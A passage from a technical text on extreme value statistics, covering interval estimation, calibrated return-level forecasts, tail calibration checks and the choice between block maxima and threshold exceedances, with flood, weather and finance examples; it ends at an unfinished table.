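The river's quantile formula contains the factor 200^ξ, because a flow above the 0.9999 quantile is 200 times rarer than a flow above the threshold. The factor grows exponentially with ξ, so raising ξ moves the quantile more than lowering ξ by the same amount. The 95% interval for ξ runs from −0.05 to 0.25. With the scale held at 10, the quantile rises from about 97 to 160 across this interval, or from 23 below the estimate to 40 above it.

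This calculation overstates the spread, because the scale and shape estimates have a correlation of about −0.67. The large-sample formulas suggest a scale of about 11.4 when ξ is −0.05 and 8.6 when ξ is 0.25. With these scales, the quantile rises only from 103 to 145.

The asymmetry increases the further we extrapolate. For the one-in-a-million level, the same two pairs of parameters give 139 and 426, compared with an estimate of 219. A symmetric interval would then be misleading at both ends.

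The data also constrain the lower end of the interval more than the upper end. Low values of the quantile require a light tail, and the largest observations in the sample make a very light tail implausible. A heavier tail mostly affects levels above the largest observation, where there are no data to rule it out. Applying the delta method to the logarithm of the quantile's distance from the threshold partly corrects for this. For the river, this gives an interval from 100 to 148, which correctly extends further above the estimate than below it, but not as far above as the profile interval.

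An extremely wide interval nearly always contains the true value, so coverage alone does not make an interval good. The *interval score* of a 95% interval is therefore its width plus 40 times the distance by which it misses the true value, if it does. Zhang and Shaby calculated this score for samples of 50 yearly maxima. When the shape ξ was between −0.3 and 0.3, an informative prior on ξ gave better average scores than vague priors, even though its intervals sometimes contained the true level too rarely. Outside that range, the vague priors did better.

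### Intervals that include the choice of threshold

All three procedures treat the threshold as known, although the analyst has usually chosen it from the same data. Murphy and colleagues account for this with a *double bootstrap*:

1. Resample all n observations with replacement.
2. Choose a threshold for the new sample with the same automatic rule that chose the original one.
3. Fit the GPD above that threshold and run the ordinary parametric bootstrap from this fit.
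4. Repeat from the start 200 times, with 200 parametric samples each time, and take the middle 95% of all 40,000 quantiles.

They tested the method on 500 simulated samples from each of two designs described earlier, the gradual one and the normal distribution. The table gives the coverage of 95% intervals for levels exceeded by one observation in n, 10n or 100n.

| Data | Level exceeded once in | Threshold treated as known | Double bootstrap |
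|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual design, n = 1,000 | n observations | 83% | 95% |
| Gradual design, n = 1,000 | 10n observations | 80% | 95% |
| Gradual design, n = 1,000 | 100n observations | 79% | 94% |
| Normal, n = 2,000 | n observations | 75% | 87% |
| Normal, n = 2,000 | 10n observations | 62% | 81% |
| Normal, n = 2,000 | 100n observations | 51% | 76% |

In the gradual design, accounting for the choice of threshold in the intervals brings their coverage close to the nominal level and makes them about 1.5 to 1.6 times as wide. Accounting only for uncertainty in the exceedance rate makes almost no difference.

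For normal data, the coverage of double-bootstrap intervals still falls well short of 95%, and the shortfall grows with the distance of extrapolation. The cause is bias, since the GPD differs noticeably from the true tail at any threshold that a sample of 2,000 allows. Resampling cannot reveal this error because all the resamples share it. An analyst should therefore expect the stated coverage only when the tail is close to a GPD at the chosen threshold.

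For the River Nidd, the double bootstrap widened the interval for the 100-year level by a factor of 1.38 and the interval for the 1,000-year level by a factor of 1.52. The calculation requires many thousands of fits, which is feasible for one river but slow for hundreds of stations.

### Why estimated levels are exceeded too often

Suppose an analyst has ten exponentially distributed waiting times. One wait in 100 exceeds log 100, or 4.61, times the true mean, so the maximum likelihood (ML) estimate of that level is 4.61 times the sample mean. This estimate is correct on average, but a new wait exceeds it with a probability of 2.3%, not 1%.

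New waits exceed the estimated level too often on average because an underestimate adds more exceedances than an equally large overestimate removes. A new wait exceeds the estimated level with a probability of 4.0% if the sample mean is 30% too low and 0.25% if it is 30% too high. The average of the two is 2.1%, more than twice the intended 1%.

The *predictive coverage probability* of an estimated level is the average probability that a new observation exceeds it. Jewson, Sweeting and Jewson (2025) calculated this probability for 12 distributions in *Reducing reliability bias in assessments of extreme weather risk using calibrating priors*. For each distribution, they simulated 5,000 samples of 50 values, fitted the same distribution to each sample by maximum likelihood, and worked out how often new values from the true distribution would exceed the fitted levels. The table gives the results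 for a normal distribution and for a GEV with ξ = −0.25.

| Stated return period (years) | Actual return period, normal | Actual return period, GEV |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 36 |
| 100 | 74 | 59 |
| 150 | 106 | 76 |
| 200 | 135 | 89 |

An estimated 200-year level based on 50 yearly maxima is exceeded about once in 89 years on average. Fitting the GEV by probability weighted moments was barely better, because it also relies on a single set of parameter estimates without accounting for their uncertainty.

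Jewson and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a government that manages 1,000 independent flood defences, each designed to have a 1% chance of failing in a given year. The government expects ten failures a year, but it would see about 17 if the design levels came from ML fits like those in the table.

These simulations draw the data from the distribution that the analyst fits, so a poorly chosen threshold or a trend that the model misses would add error. The gap between stated and actual probabilities also depends on the sample size and on how far the forecast extends into the tail. *Maximum Likelihood and Calibrating Prior Prediction Reliability Bias Reference Charts* (2025) reports this gap for 18 models, with samples of 5 to 200 and probabilities from 1/2 to 1/500. In a GEV example with ten maxima, new values exceeded the 500-year level more than 25 times as often as stated. With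 30 maxima, the stated and actual probabilities began to differ at about the ten-year level, and with 130 maxima at about the 50-year level.

Extra parameters widen the gap between the stated and actual return periods. For 100 maxima and a true shape parameter of zero, a stated 200-year level had an actual return period of about 130 years under the ordinary GEV. When the location, scale and shape could all change with another variable, such as global temperature, the actual return period fell to about 70 years. Climate studies often need such trends.

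When the estimated shape is negative, observations may also exceed the fitted upper bound, as happened in the Pacific Northwest heatwave. For a GEV with a trend in its location, the charts give a probability that the next value exceeds this bound of roughly 5% with a sample of ten maxima and roughly 0.1% with 200.

### Calibrating priors

A Bayesian forecast averages the probability of exceeding a level over all plausible parameter sets, as in the Venezuelan rainfall example, which used three shapes. The T-year level is the level at which this average equals 1/T. Because heavy-tailed sets contribute most to the average, this level is usually higher than the ML estimate.

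The result depends on the prior, so Jewson and colleagues look for *calibrating priors*, which make the forecast probabilities match the actual frequencies. For the exponential distribution, a prior proportional to one over the rate does this exactly. If s is the sum of the n observations, the level exceeded with probability p is

$$\hat x_p=s\left(p^{-1/n}-1\right).$$

A new observation exceeds c times s with probability $(1+c)^{-n}$, whatever the true mean, and setting this equal to p gives the formula. For ten observations and p = 0.01, the level is 5.85 times the sample mean instead of 4.61. This level is too high on average, and the upward bias brings the exceedance probability down to 1%.

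For any distribution with only location and scale parameters, such as the normal or the Gumbel, a prior proportional to 1/σ gives exactly calibrated forecasts. Shifting and rescaling the data can turn any member of such a family into any other, so one prior can work equally well for all of them. This argument fails for the GEV and the GPD because shifting and rescaling do not change the shape parameter ξ.

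Jewson and colleagues therefore searched for a prior by trial and error. The best one they found for the GEV is proportional to 1/σ and constant in ξ. With 50 maxima, it gave exceedance probabilities slightly below the stated ones, and with 100 maxima it was almost perfectly calibrated. It also worked well for the GPD with 100 values. With 25 values it did less well for both models, but still much better than ML.

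Averaging over only the location and scale, with ξ fixed at its ML estimate, left a large calibration gap, so uncertainty in the shape accounts for much of the problem. Jeffreys's prior did worse than ML, so a Bayesian forecast is not necessarily calibrated just because it averages over the parameters.

With very small samples, a simpler distribution can forecast better even when it is wrong. For 25 maxima from a GEV with ξ = −0.25, a normal distribution with its calibrating prior was better calibrated than the GEV with the 1/σ prior. The Gumbel was better when ξ was −0.01. These were only two cases, and neither had a heavy tail.

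Jewson and colleagues applied the method to 122 years of yearly maximum temperatures at De Bilt in the Netherlands. The GEV fitted by maximum likelihood gave a return period of 90 years for the 2018 heatwave in the climate of 2022. Three models with calibrating priors (a GEV, a normal and a logistic distribution) gave return periods between 34 and 52 years. The normal model scored slightly better than the GEV on a criterion that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, but that comparison mostly reflects ordinary years.

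Confidence intervals and calibrated forecasts can seem to disagree. At De Bilt, the calibrated GEV forecast lay within the 90% confidence interval around the ML return probabilities for short return periods, but outside it beyond about 1,500 years. The interval describes where the curve of a single GEV might be, while the forecast averages over many GEVs and has a heavier tail than any of them whose tail is bounded or exponential. An engineer who wants a stated failure rate needs the forecast rather than an interval for the true quantile.

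### Tail calibration

Simulations can test a forecasting method, but someone who receives forecasts in practice has only the forecasts and the outcomes. The usual check is to calculate F(y) for each outcome y, where F is the forecast distribution. If the forecasts are calibrated, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. But nearly all of them come from ordinary outcomes, so a forecast can pass this check even if its tail is wrong.

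Scores that compare forecasts have a similar weakness. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved that for any proper scoring rule (a score that rewards honest forecasts), some forecast with the wrong tail scores almost as well as the true distribution. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) extends this result to several scores used together and proposes checking the tail directly instead.

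They check how often outcomes exceed a high level t and how large the exceedances are. For n forecasts $F_i$ with outcomes $y_i$, the *occurrence ratio* is the number of outcomes above t divided by the number that the forecasts imply, which is the sum of $1-F_i(t)$. It should be close to 1. For the size of each exceedance they calculate

$$z_i=\frac{F_i(y_i)-F_i(t)}{1-F_i(t)},$$

which is the forecast probability that an exceedance would be no larger than the one observed. For the river model with t = 50, a flow of 70 gives z = 0.84. These values should spread evenly between 0 and 1.

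One curve combines both checks:

$$R_t(u)=\frac{\#\{i:\ y_i>t,\ z_i\le u\}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-F_i(t)\right]}.$$

If the forecasts are tail calibrated, $R_t(u)$ approaches u for every u between 0 and 1 as t rises. Suppose that 1,000 forecasts each give a 2% probability of exceeding t, so 20 exceedances are expected. If 30 occur, $R_t(1)$ is 1.5. If only 12 of these have z of 0.5 or less, $R_t(0.5)$ is 0.6, and the other 18 were larger than the median forecast for values above t. Both results suggest that the forecast tail is too light. The largest gap between $R_t(u)$ and u, here at least 0.5, summarises the error in one number.

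Suppose that the outcomes satisfy the condition for the GPD limit, that the forecast tails approach one fixed GPD, and that the exceedance probabilities are correct in the limit. Allen and colleagues prove that the forecasts are then tail calibrated exactly when the shape is correct and the scale is correct in the limit. Tail calibration can also be checked for distributions without a GPD limit.

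The test used 81,548 pairs of one-day-ahead daily rainfall forecasts and outcomes from 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018. It compared three methods: the 51 simulations of a weather model, a smooth distribution with the same mean and spread, and a version with a statistical correction learned from past forecasts. At 5, 10 and 15 millimetres, roughly the 97th to 99.5th percentiles, all three had tails that were too light, and the error grew with the level. The corrected forecasts looked much more reliable on the standard check, so a forecaster who relied on it would have missed the problem.

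A forecast can be tail calibrated but uninformative, as when someone issues the same long-run rainfall distribution every day. Allen and colleagues therefore also propose checking tail calibration separately within groups of forecasts. In a simulated example, they sorted the outcomes into three groups by the variable that determined each outcome's distribution. A forecaster who always issued the long-run distribution passed the overall check but failed it within the groups.

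### Extrapolations checked against larger samples

The best evidence about a far extrapolation comes from settings where the missing data can later be obtained, such as climate models. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, simulated 50,000 summers in a simplified climate model with an unchanging climate. This gave them nearly direct estimates of how often very hot weeks occur over France and the American Midwest. They then fitted GPDs to 100 separate data sets of 400 summers and extrapolated each one.

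The correct return periods, even the longest, lay between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the GPD estimates. But that range was very wide, and the estimates depended strongly on which 400 summers went into the fit. Lancelin and colleagues conclude that such estimates are unreliable. Their results show no clear bias in the GPD, but 400 values contain little information about an event that occurs once in 10,000 years.

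Lancelin and colleagues' own method runs 400 simulations in parallel and stops at intervals to forecast, with a fast AI weather model, which of them are heading for a heatwave. It duplicates the promising ones, ends others, and corrects the probabilities for this selection. Its estimates were accurate for return periods up to 50,000 years. At return periods around 10,000 years, the GPD's uncertainty range was up to four times as wide as the method's. When they used the AI model alone to simulate 50,000 summers, the return periods were wrong even for events that occur once in a few decades.

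The comparison favours the new method because it can run the climate model again, while a hydrologist with 50 years of river flow records cannot generate more data. The comparison is also weaker at the longest return periods, since 50,000 summers contain only about five 10,000-year events.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) applies extreme value theory to language models, which developers test on relatively few queries before users send them billions. The paper estimates, for each test query, the probability that the model responds in some harmful way, such as helping with a dangerous chemical synthesis. It then extrapolates how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. When checked against larger sets of queries, the forecasts were useful for up to about a thousand times as many queries as the original test. This supports extrapolation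 when the new queries resemble the tested ones, but real users may ask for something of a different kind.

### Whether any data can justify a far extrapolation

The hydrologist Vít Klemeš objected to estimating 1,000-year or 10,000-year floods from short records. In *Tall Tales about Tails of Hydrological Distributions* (2000), he argued that the far end of a fitted curve comes from a mathematical formula and data on ordinary floods, neither of which shows how a catchment behaves in an extreme flood. If so, more refined statistics would make the estimates look more rigorous without making them more accurate.

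No 50-year record can confirm a 10,000-year level, because tails that fit the data equally well up to the largest observation can differ beyond it. The limit theorems do not remove this problem, because they assume that one unchanging process produces all the values. Jewson and colleagues point out that yearly weather maxima come from seasons with different distributions, and that slow climate variations and wrongly modelled trends also break the assumption. A flood from a kind of storm absent from the record would break it too. None of the confidence intervals in this section account for that possibility, since they all assume the model is correct.

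One reply is that someone has to choose the height of a dam now, and every choice implies some belief about rare floods. Stuart Coles's 2001 textbook, *An Introduction to Statistical Modeling of Extreme Values*, accepts that extrapolation requires the process to behave smoothly but adds that nobody has proposed a more credible alternative. This justifies choosing the GEV or the GPD over an arbitrary curve, but the resulting estimate may still be inaccurate.

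Other responses try to shorten the extrapolation. An analyst can test whether max-stability or threshold stability holds within the record, pool data from many sites, or use a physical model to simulate larger events. Physical models can also represent mechanisms missing from the record, but their extremes may not match those of the real world. Lancelin and colleagues leave this question open for their own model.

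Data from many sites can also be used to test a forecasting method. Ten years of data from 1,000 independent stations should contain about 100 exceedances of the stations' 100-year levels. If the method had the error that Jewson and colleagues found for 50 maxima, there would be about 170, a difference that is easy to detect. The same data should contain only about one exceedance of a 10,000-year level, so they could reveal a very large error in those levels but could not confirm that the levels are accurate. Neighbouring stations share storms, which reduces the number of independent tests.

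## When to prefer block maxima and when to prefer exceedances

Many statisticians prefer exceedances because a block can hold several large values, and the block maxima method keeps only the largest. In a rainfall exercise from TU Delft, 45 years of data give 45 yearly maxima but 136 exceedances of a threshold.

Block maxima leave out some of the largest observations but usually include the most extreme ones. If we cut 10,000 independent observations into 100 blocks of 100, the block maxima include, on average, about 64 of the 100 largest observations. The other 36 maxima come from blocks with none of the top 100, but they still carry some information about the tail. The five largest observations lie in five different blocks, and so are all included, with a probability of about 90%. Which method is more accurate depends on how well each limit distribution fits the data and on what the analyst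 wants to estimate.

### How fast each model converges

For independent data, the bias of each model depends on the second-order parameter ρ, which describes how fast the tail approaches its limit. Bücher and Zhou point out that the two models can have different values of ρ for the same data. The GPD approximates 1 − F, the probability that one observation exceeds a level. The GEV approximates $F^m=\exp(m\log F)$, so its accuracy depends on −log F. These two quantities are nearly equal in the tail:

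$$-\log F=(1-F)+\tfrac12(1-F)^2+\dots$$

The tail probabilities of generalized extreme value and generalized Pareto distributions with the same parameters differ by a fraction of about 1/(2t) at the level that one observation in t exceeds, or 0.5% for t = 100. If the data follow one distribution exactly, the relative error of the other therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/t, which corresponds to a second-order parameter of ρ = −1.

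Exponential, uniform and Pareto data follow a GPD exactly, so an analyst can use every observation as an exceedance. Fréchet and GEV data are already distributed like block maxima, so blocks of length one are enough. The table gives the values of ρ from Bücher and Zhou and the resulting rates at which the error of the estimated shape falls as the sample size n grows. A ρ of −∞ means the model fits exactly.

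| Data | ρ for exceedances | ρ for block maxima | Error with exceedances | Error with block maxima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPD, exponential, uniform | −∞ | −1 | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/3) |
| GEV, Fréchet, reversed Weibull | −1 | −∞ | n^(−1/3) | n^(−1/2) |
| Student-t with 4 degrees of freedom | −1/2 | −1/2 | n^(−1/4) | n^(−1/4) |
| Normal, and most gamma and Weibull distributions | 0 | 0 | Slower than any power of n | Slower than any power of n |

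With a thousand times as much data, an error of order n^(−1/2) falls by a factor of 32 and one of order n^(−1/3) by a factor of 10. This advantage is large when one model fits exactly, but real data rarely follow either model that closely. For Student-t data with more than two degrees of freedom, a common model for share returns, the tail approaches its limit more slowly than 1/t. The difference between 1 − F and −log F then hardly matters, and both methods converge at the same rate.

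Bücher and Zhou conclude, "There is no winner." They list a test of which method suits a given data set as an open problem, so an analyst cannot just use the table to choose between them.

### Variance and bias at equal rates

When the rates are equal, the choice depends on the variance and the bias. *On the block maxima method in extreme value theory* (Ferreira and de Haan, 2015) compared the two methods using probability weighted moments (PWM). *Maximum likelihood estimators based on the block maxima method* (Dombry and Ferreira, 2017) extended the comparison to maximum likelihood (ML). In both papers, k is the number of blocks or exceedances.

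| Estimator of the shape | Smaller variance at the same k | Smaller bias at the same k | Smaller error when each method uses its best k |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML | Block maxima | Exceedances | Exceedances |
| PWM | Block maxima | Exceedances, except that the biases are equal at ρ = 0 | Usually block maxima |

Of the four combinations of ML or PWM with block maxima or exceedances, ML with exceedances has the smallest error when each uses its best k. With PWM, exceedances can have a smaller error than block maxima only when ξ is above about 0.2, and then only for some values of ρ. Ferreira and de Haan found a similar pattern for PWM estimates of high quantiles.

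At equal k, block maxima give a lower variance than exceedances, probably because they cover a wider range of the distribution, which helps to determine the shape. Some of the maxima lie below the threshold, and these lower values also increase the bias. When ξ = 0, the ML shape estimate has a variance of about 0.48/k with block maxima and 1/k with exceedances, so one block maximum gives about as much information on the shape as two exceedances. Exceedances have the advantage of being more numerous, which is why block maxima are said to waste data.

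For an estimator with variance V/k and a bias of B times the gap A(n/k), the earlier calculation of the best k gives a smallest possible mean squared error proportional to

$$\left(B^2\right)^{1/(1-2\rho)}\;V^{-2\rho/(1-2\rho)}.$$

If one method has 0.48 times the variance of another and twice the bias, its smallest mean squared error is 0.97 times the other's when ρ = −1 and 1.39 times when ρ = −1/2. The ratio is larger at ρ = −1/2 because bias matters more when the tail converges slowly.

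These results hold for independent data, very large samples, shape parameters between −1/2 and 1/2, and values of ρ between −1 and 0. They also depend on the analyst knowing the best k. In practice a threshold is easy to adjust, while blocks of environmental data are usually a year long.

### Simulations with records of realistic length

Cunnane found in 1973 that exceedances give a more precise high quantile only if there are at least 1.65 of them per block. This result is for maximum likelihood with ξ fixed at zero, where the error in a distant return level comes mainly from the scale. The estimated scale has variance 0.608σ²/N with N block maxima and σ²/k with k exceedances, and these are equal when k = N/0.608 = 1.65N. If the shape must also be estimated, the variances above imply that about two exceedances per block are needed.

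In other comparisons, the better method depends on the estimator and the tail. According to Ferreira and de Haan, Wang found in 1991 that the two methods are equally efficient for high quantiles with PWM. Madsen, Rasmussen and Rosbjerg (1997), in *Comparison of annual maximum series and partial duration series methods for modeling*, compared the uncertainty of T-year levels under three estimators. With ML, exceedances were more efficient. With PWM and ordinary moments, exceedances were generally better for heavy tails and block maxima for bounded ones. Madsen and colleagues recommended exceedances for most single-site work in hydrology, where they considered heavy tails far more common.

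Caires (2009), in *A comparative simulation study of the annual maxima and the peaks-over-threshold methods*, ran two sets of simulations for the Dutch flood defences, which needed levels with return periods of 4,000 and 10,000 years. The first set drew independent data directly from the two models, with one block maximum and five exceedances per year, 100,000 times for each case. With ξ = 0 and PWM estimation, the RMSE of the 10,000-year level was 5.3 times the scale with 50 yearly maxima and 3.9 times the scale with 250 exceedances. With 10 years of data the figures were 26.9 and 12.3, and with 200 years they were 2.2 and 1.8. Caires's tables give errors as percentages of the true level, which exaggerates the advantage of exceedances because the true level was 9.2 times the scale for block maxima and 10.8 times the scale for exceedances.

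Caires also compared the methods at equal numbers of observations. With 50 yearly maxima, the RMSE of the shape estimate was 0.11 to 0.12, while 50 exceedances gave 0.17 to 0.20 and 100 exceedances gave 0.12 to 0.14. This agrees with the calculation that one block maximum is about as informative as two exceedances.

The second set imitated real measurements. Caires simulated a value every three hours, with the seasonal cycle of a North Sea wave buoy and a correlation between successive values taken from Atlantic wave data. A program then fitted the GEV to yearly maxima and the GPD to storm peaks above a threshold chosen where the shape estimate varied least. The table shows the results for the 10,000-year level over 1,000 simulated series with ξ = 0, as percentages of the true level.

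| Years of data | RMSE, block maxima | RMSE, exceedances | Bias, block maxima | Bias, exceedances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 162 | 55 | +46 | +10 |
| 20 | 76 | 32 | +18 | +2 |
| 50 | 28 | 17 | +6 | −5 |
| 100 | 19 | 13 | +3 | −7 |
| 200 | 12 | 11 | +1 | −7 |

Exceedances are much more accurate than block maxima for short records, but the advantage nearly disappears at 200 years. At that length, squared bias makes up 38% of the mean squared error for exceedances, and more data would not remove it. Two features of the design may contribute. The program used at most 300 storm peaks, or 1.5 per year in a 200-year record, which is below the break-even point. It also kept only the peak of each storm, which Fawcett and Walshaw found can bias return levels downwards.

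Caires recommended exceedances with PWM for every variable used in the Dutch assessments. The tables support this for short records but not for long records with a clearly bounded tail. With 100 years of data and a fitted shape of −0.25 for the simulated yearly maxima, the RMSE of the 10,000-year level was 1.9% for block maxima and 2.8% for exceedances. Caires also concluded that, with 200 years of data, exceedances had about two thirds the error of block maxima for shapes above −0.1. The tables show this ratio at ξ = 0.1, but at ξ = 0 it is about 0.9.

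Another Dutch study, *Uncertainties in extreme surge level* (van den Brink et al., 2005), made the opposite recommendation. It divided 7,540 years of simulated storm surges at Delfzijl into 65 records of 116 years and estimated the 10,000-year surge from each. The GPD estimates tended to be too low and were sensitive to the threshold, which no objective method could set from a single record. Van den Brink and colleagues therefore preferred the GEV fitted to the maximum of each storm season.

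The two studies agree more than their recommendations suggest, since Caires's exceedance estimates were also too low for long records. At 100 years, the exceedance estimates still had a smaller total error than the GEV estimates in Caires's simulations when ξ was zero, because their variance was much lower. An engineer who fears underestimating a surge more than overestimating it could still reasonably choose the GEV.

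### Clustered data

When extremes come in clusters, Bücher and Zhou recommend exceedances for estimating a quantile of single observations and block maxima for estimating the T-year return level. Each method can also estimate the other quantity, but only through the conversions with the extremal index θ given earlier.

Having to estimate θ is a weak reason to use block maxima, which discard most of a short record. For the river with clusters of two (θ = 0.5), the 100-year level from exceedances was about 130. Estimating θ as 0.4 or 0.6 would change that level to 126 or 134. This error of about 4 is small compared with the standard error of 12 that came from estimating the scale and shape for a less extreme quantile.

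Clustering usually increases the variance of the GPD estimates, as described earlier, but it has little effect on the variance of the GEV estimates, because successive yearly maxima are nearly independent even when successive days are not. In Caires's simulations with 50 years of data and ξ = 0, the RMSE of the 10,000-year level was 28% for the dependent, seasonal series and 29% for independent maxima. Bücher and Zhou note that nobody has yet worked out a general theoretical comparison of the two methods for dependent data, because the link between their biases is unknown.

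### Incomplete records, seasons and trends

Old flood records and archives of long climate simulations often contain only yearly maxima. That is too little data for a GPD analysis, so block maxima are the choice in these cases. Additional information about historical floods, where it exists, improves both methods by similar amounts, according to work by Martins and Stedinger that Ferreira and de Haan summarise.

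Yearly blocks also avoid having to model seasonal variation. A threshold analysis needs seasonal thresholds, like those for the Yeovilton gusts, but it can show when in the year the risk is highest.

Trends are easy to include in the GEV. Climate researchers usually let the location follow a covariate, such as the global mean temperature $g_t$ in year t in the study of the 2021 heatwave:

$$\mu_t=\mu_0+\mu_1 g_t,$$

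and estimate μ₀, μ₁, σ and ξ together by maximum likelihood. The return level then differs from year to year. Suppose that μ = 100, σ = 20 and ξ = 0.1, so that the 100-year level is 216.8. If warming raises the location to 110, a yearly maximum exceeds 216.8 with probability 1.4%, and its return period falls to 73 years. For rainfall, researchers often assume instead that the location and scale grow by the same percentage. A 10% increase in both would reduce the return period to 53 years, so the assumed form of the trend matters as much as its size.

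The same trend is harder to express with a fixed threshold, because a single GEV coefficient becomes two linked trends in the exceedance model. By the conversion rules between the models, raising the GEV location from 100 to 110 increases the yearly rate of exceedances of 150 from 0.107 to 0.162 and lowers the GPD scale from 25 to 24. An analyst can keep the single trend and still use every value above the threshold by fitting the Poisson process for exceedances with the GEV's parameters.

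Neves and Xu (2025), in *A hybrid-Hill estimator enabled by heavy-tailed block maxima*, note that no large-sample theory for GEV models with covariates accounts for the GEV's approximation error. Each covariate also adds parameters, which widens the gap described earlier between stated and actual return periods.

### Forecasts that follow current volatility

Banks often need to forecast tomorrow's one-in-100 loss, which can differ greatly from the long-run one because large price changes tend to follow large price changes. A GPD fitted to all past losses gives nearly the same forecast in calm and turbulent markets. Over many years, losses may exceed that forecast on about one day in 100, but those days cluster in crises.

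McNeil and Frey (2000), in *Estimation of tail-related risk measures for heteroscedastic financial time series*, combined the GPD with a model of volatility:

1. Fit a GARCH model to the last 1,000 daily returns. In this model, tomorrow's variance is a weighted sum of a constant, today's variance and the square of today's unexpected return.
2. Divide each day's unexpected return by that day's estimated volatility. The results, called standardised residuals, show much less clustering than the returns.
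3. Fit a GPD to the 100 largest standardised losses and calculate their quantile $z_q$.
4. Forecast tomorrow's loss level as $\mu_{t+1}+\sigma_{t+1}z_q$, where $\mu_{t+1}$ is the expected loss and $\sigma_{t+1}$ is the forecast volatility.

Suppose that 10% of standardised losses exceed 1.3, and that the excesses follow a GPD with scale 0.55 and shape ξ = 0.15. The 99% quantile of the standardised losses is then 2.8, compared with 2.3 under a normal distribution. If the expected loss is zero, the forecast 99% quantile is 2.8% of the portfolio when volatility is 1% a day and 8.4% when it is 3%.

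McNeil and Frey tested the method on the S&P 500, the German DAX index, BMW shares, the dollar–pound exchange rate and the gold price. For each series they forecast the 95%, 99% and 99.5% levels one day ahead and counted how often losses exceeded them. Their method came closest to the expected count in 11 of the 15 cases, and a statistical test never rejected it. The same test rejected the GARCH model with normal residuals in 11 cases. On the S&P 500, the expected number of losses above the 99% level over 7,414 days was 74. There were 73 with the GPD and 104 with normal residuals.

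Exceedances suit this task because the target is a quantile of a single day's loss and the data are plentiful. A yearly or quarterly maximum mixes days with very different volatility, so it gives little information about tomorrow. The volatility model used with exceedances adds error, however, and a sudden shock on a calm day can still exceed the forecast by a wide margin. Block maxima suit questions about a whole period better, as in Bücher and Segers's forecasts of the largest loss in the next quarter.

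### Official practice

Dutch authorities used exceedances to estimate the loads on their flood defences. *A study on the choice of the threshold in extreme value analyses* (Caires and Roscoe, 2010) describes their peaks-over-threshold analysis, which used an informal rule for the threshold, and tests whether a formal selection procedure would improve it. At the time, Dutch law required the main defences to be checked every five years against loads with return periods from 250 to 10,000 years, depending on the area.

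In the United States, the National Weather Service uses yearly maxima in the recent volumes of NOAA Atlas 14, its reference for the rainfall that drains and dams must handle. It fits the GEV to them with L-moments pooled across neighbouring stations. Bulletin 17C, the federal guidelines for river floods, also uses yearly maxima but fits the log-Pearson type III distribution instead of the GEV.

International guidance leaves the choice open. A World Meteorological Organization report on extreme water levels assesses both methods. *Extreme value analysis* (Caires, 2011), a technical report on wave data, also covers an intermediate method that keeps the r largest values of each block. With r = 3, 50 years of data provide 150 values instead of 50, and yearly blocks still account for seasonality. The r largest values must come from separate storms, or the analyst will count the same event several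 times.

### The hybrid-Hill estimator

Neves and Xu's estimator applies a threshold to the block maxima themselves. Sort the k block maxima as $M_{(1)}\le\dots\le M_{(k)}$ and apply Hill's formula to the $k_0$ largest:

$$\hat\xi=\frac{1}{k_0}\sum_{i=0}^{k_0-1}\log\frac{M_{(k-i)}}{M_{(k-k_0)}}.$$

This works for heavy tails because the maximum of $m$ independent observations exceeds a very high level $x$ with probability $1-F(x)^m$, or approximately $m(1-F(x))$. The upper tail of the maxima is therefore a power law with the same $\xi$ as the original data, even for short blocks. Discarding the small maxima also removes values that can distort a GEV fit, such as the rainfall of very dry months. The estimator's large-sample variance is $\xi^2/k_0$, the same as for Hill's estimator with $k_0$ exceedances.

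Neves and Xu simulated samples of 5,000 observations, each split into 250 blocks of 20. They compared their estimator, with and without bias correction, to a GEV fitted by ML to all the block maxima. For Fréchet, Pareto and Burr data, at least one version soon had a smaller bias or mean squared error than ML as k₀ increased. For data from a GEV or a GPD, the corrected version was competitive only for small k₀.

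The comparison favours the hybrid estimator in the Pareto and Fréchet cases, because Hill's formula suits a pure power law. Like Hill's estimator, but unlike the GEV fit, it changes when a constant is added to the data. It also offers little when the full record is available, because the 25 largest maxima are then almost the same values as the 25 largest observations. In 5,000 observations, the 25 largest contain on average only about one pair from the same block of 20. In Neves and Xu's simulations, the hybrid estimator's results were close to those of Hill's estimator. Its main use is for heavy-tailed records that contain only maxima, when the GEV fits the smaller maxima badly.

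### The metastatistical approach

Marani and Ignaccolo (2015), in *A metastatistical approach to rainfall extremes*, avoid both limit theorems. They fit a distribution to the rainfall of all wet days, separately for each year or short group of years, and calculate the distribution of the yearly maximum from it. If year j has $n_j$ wet days with distribution $F_j$, the probability that a yearly maximum is at most x is the average over the M years of data:

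$$\Pr(\text{maximum}\le x)=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}F_j(x)^{n_j}.$$

The method uses a Weibull distribution for $F_j$. It draws on perhaps 100 values a year instead of one or a few, and it allows for differences between years. Suppose that each year has 100 wet days and that a wet day brings more than x millimetres with probability $\exp\{-(x/C)^{0.8}\}$. If C is 10 every year, a yearly maximum above 150 millimetres has a return period of 62 years. If C is 8 in half of the years and 12 in the other half, the return period falls to 37 years, because the wetter years produce nearly all the maxima above 150 millimetres.

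*On the emergence of rainfall extremes from ordinary events* (Zorzetto, Botter and Marani, 2016) compared the approach with standard extreme value methods on long rainfall records and reported estimation errors up to about 50% smaller when the return period was longer than the record used for fitting.

The gain depends on the Weibull distribution being accurate far into the tail. Ordinary wet days largely determine its parameters, so the method has the same risk described at the start for distributions fitted to all the data. A Weibull tail also has a limiting shape of zero, whereas Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis found positive shapes in most rainfall records. Tests on long records provide evidence for return periods up to about the length of the records, but not for a 10,000-year level.

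Serinaldi, Lombardo and Kilsby (2025), in *Non-asymptotic distributions of water extremes*, raise two further objections. First, the approach requires specifying the distribution of the ordinary values, and averaging that distribution over the years already gives the upper tail directly, so they consider the extra step to the yearly maximum redundant. Second, they show that versions designed for independent data can be strongly biased when the analyst declusters correlated data first. In calling the extra step redundant, they do not dispute that using more data can reduce the variance. The approach is therefore most useful as a second estimate for short daily rainfall records, where the Weibull distribution fits the large values as well as the ordinary ones.

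### Choosing a model

The table applies to a single record. The limits in years come mainly from Caires's simulations, so they are rough.

| Situation | Preferred model | Reason |
|---|---|---|
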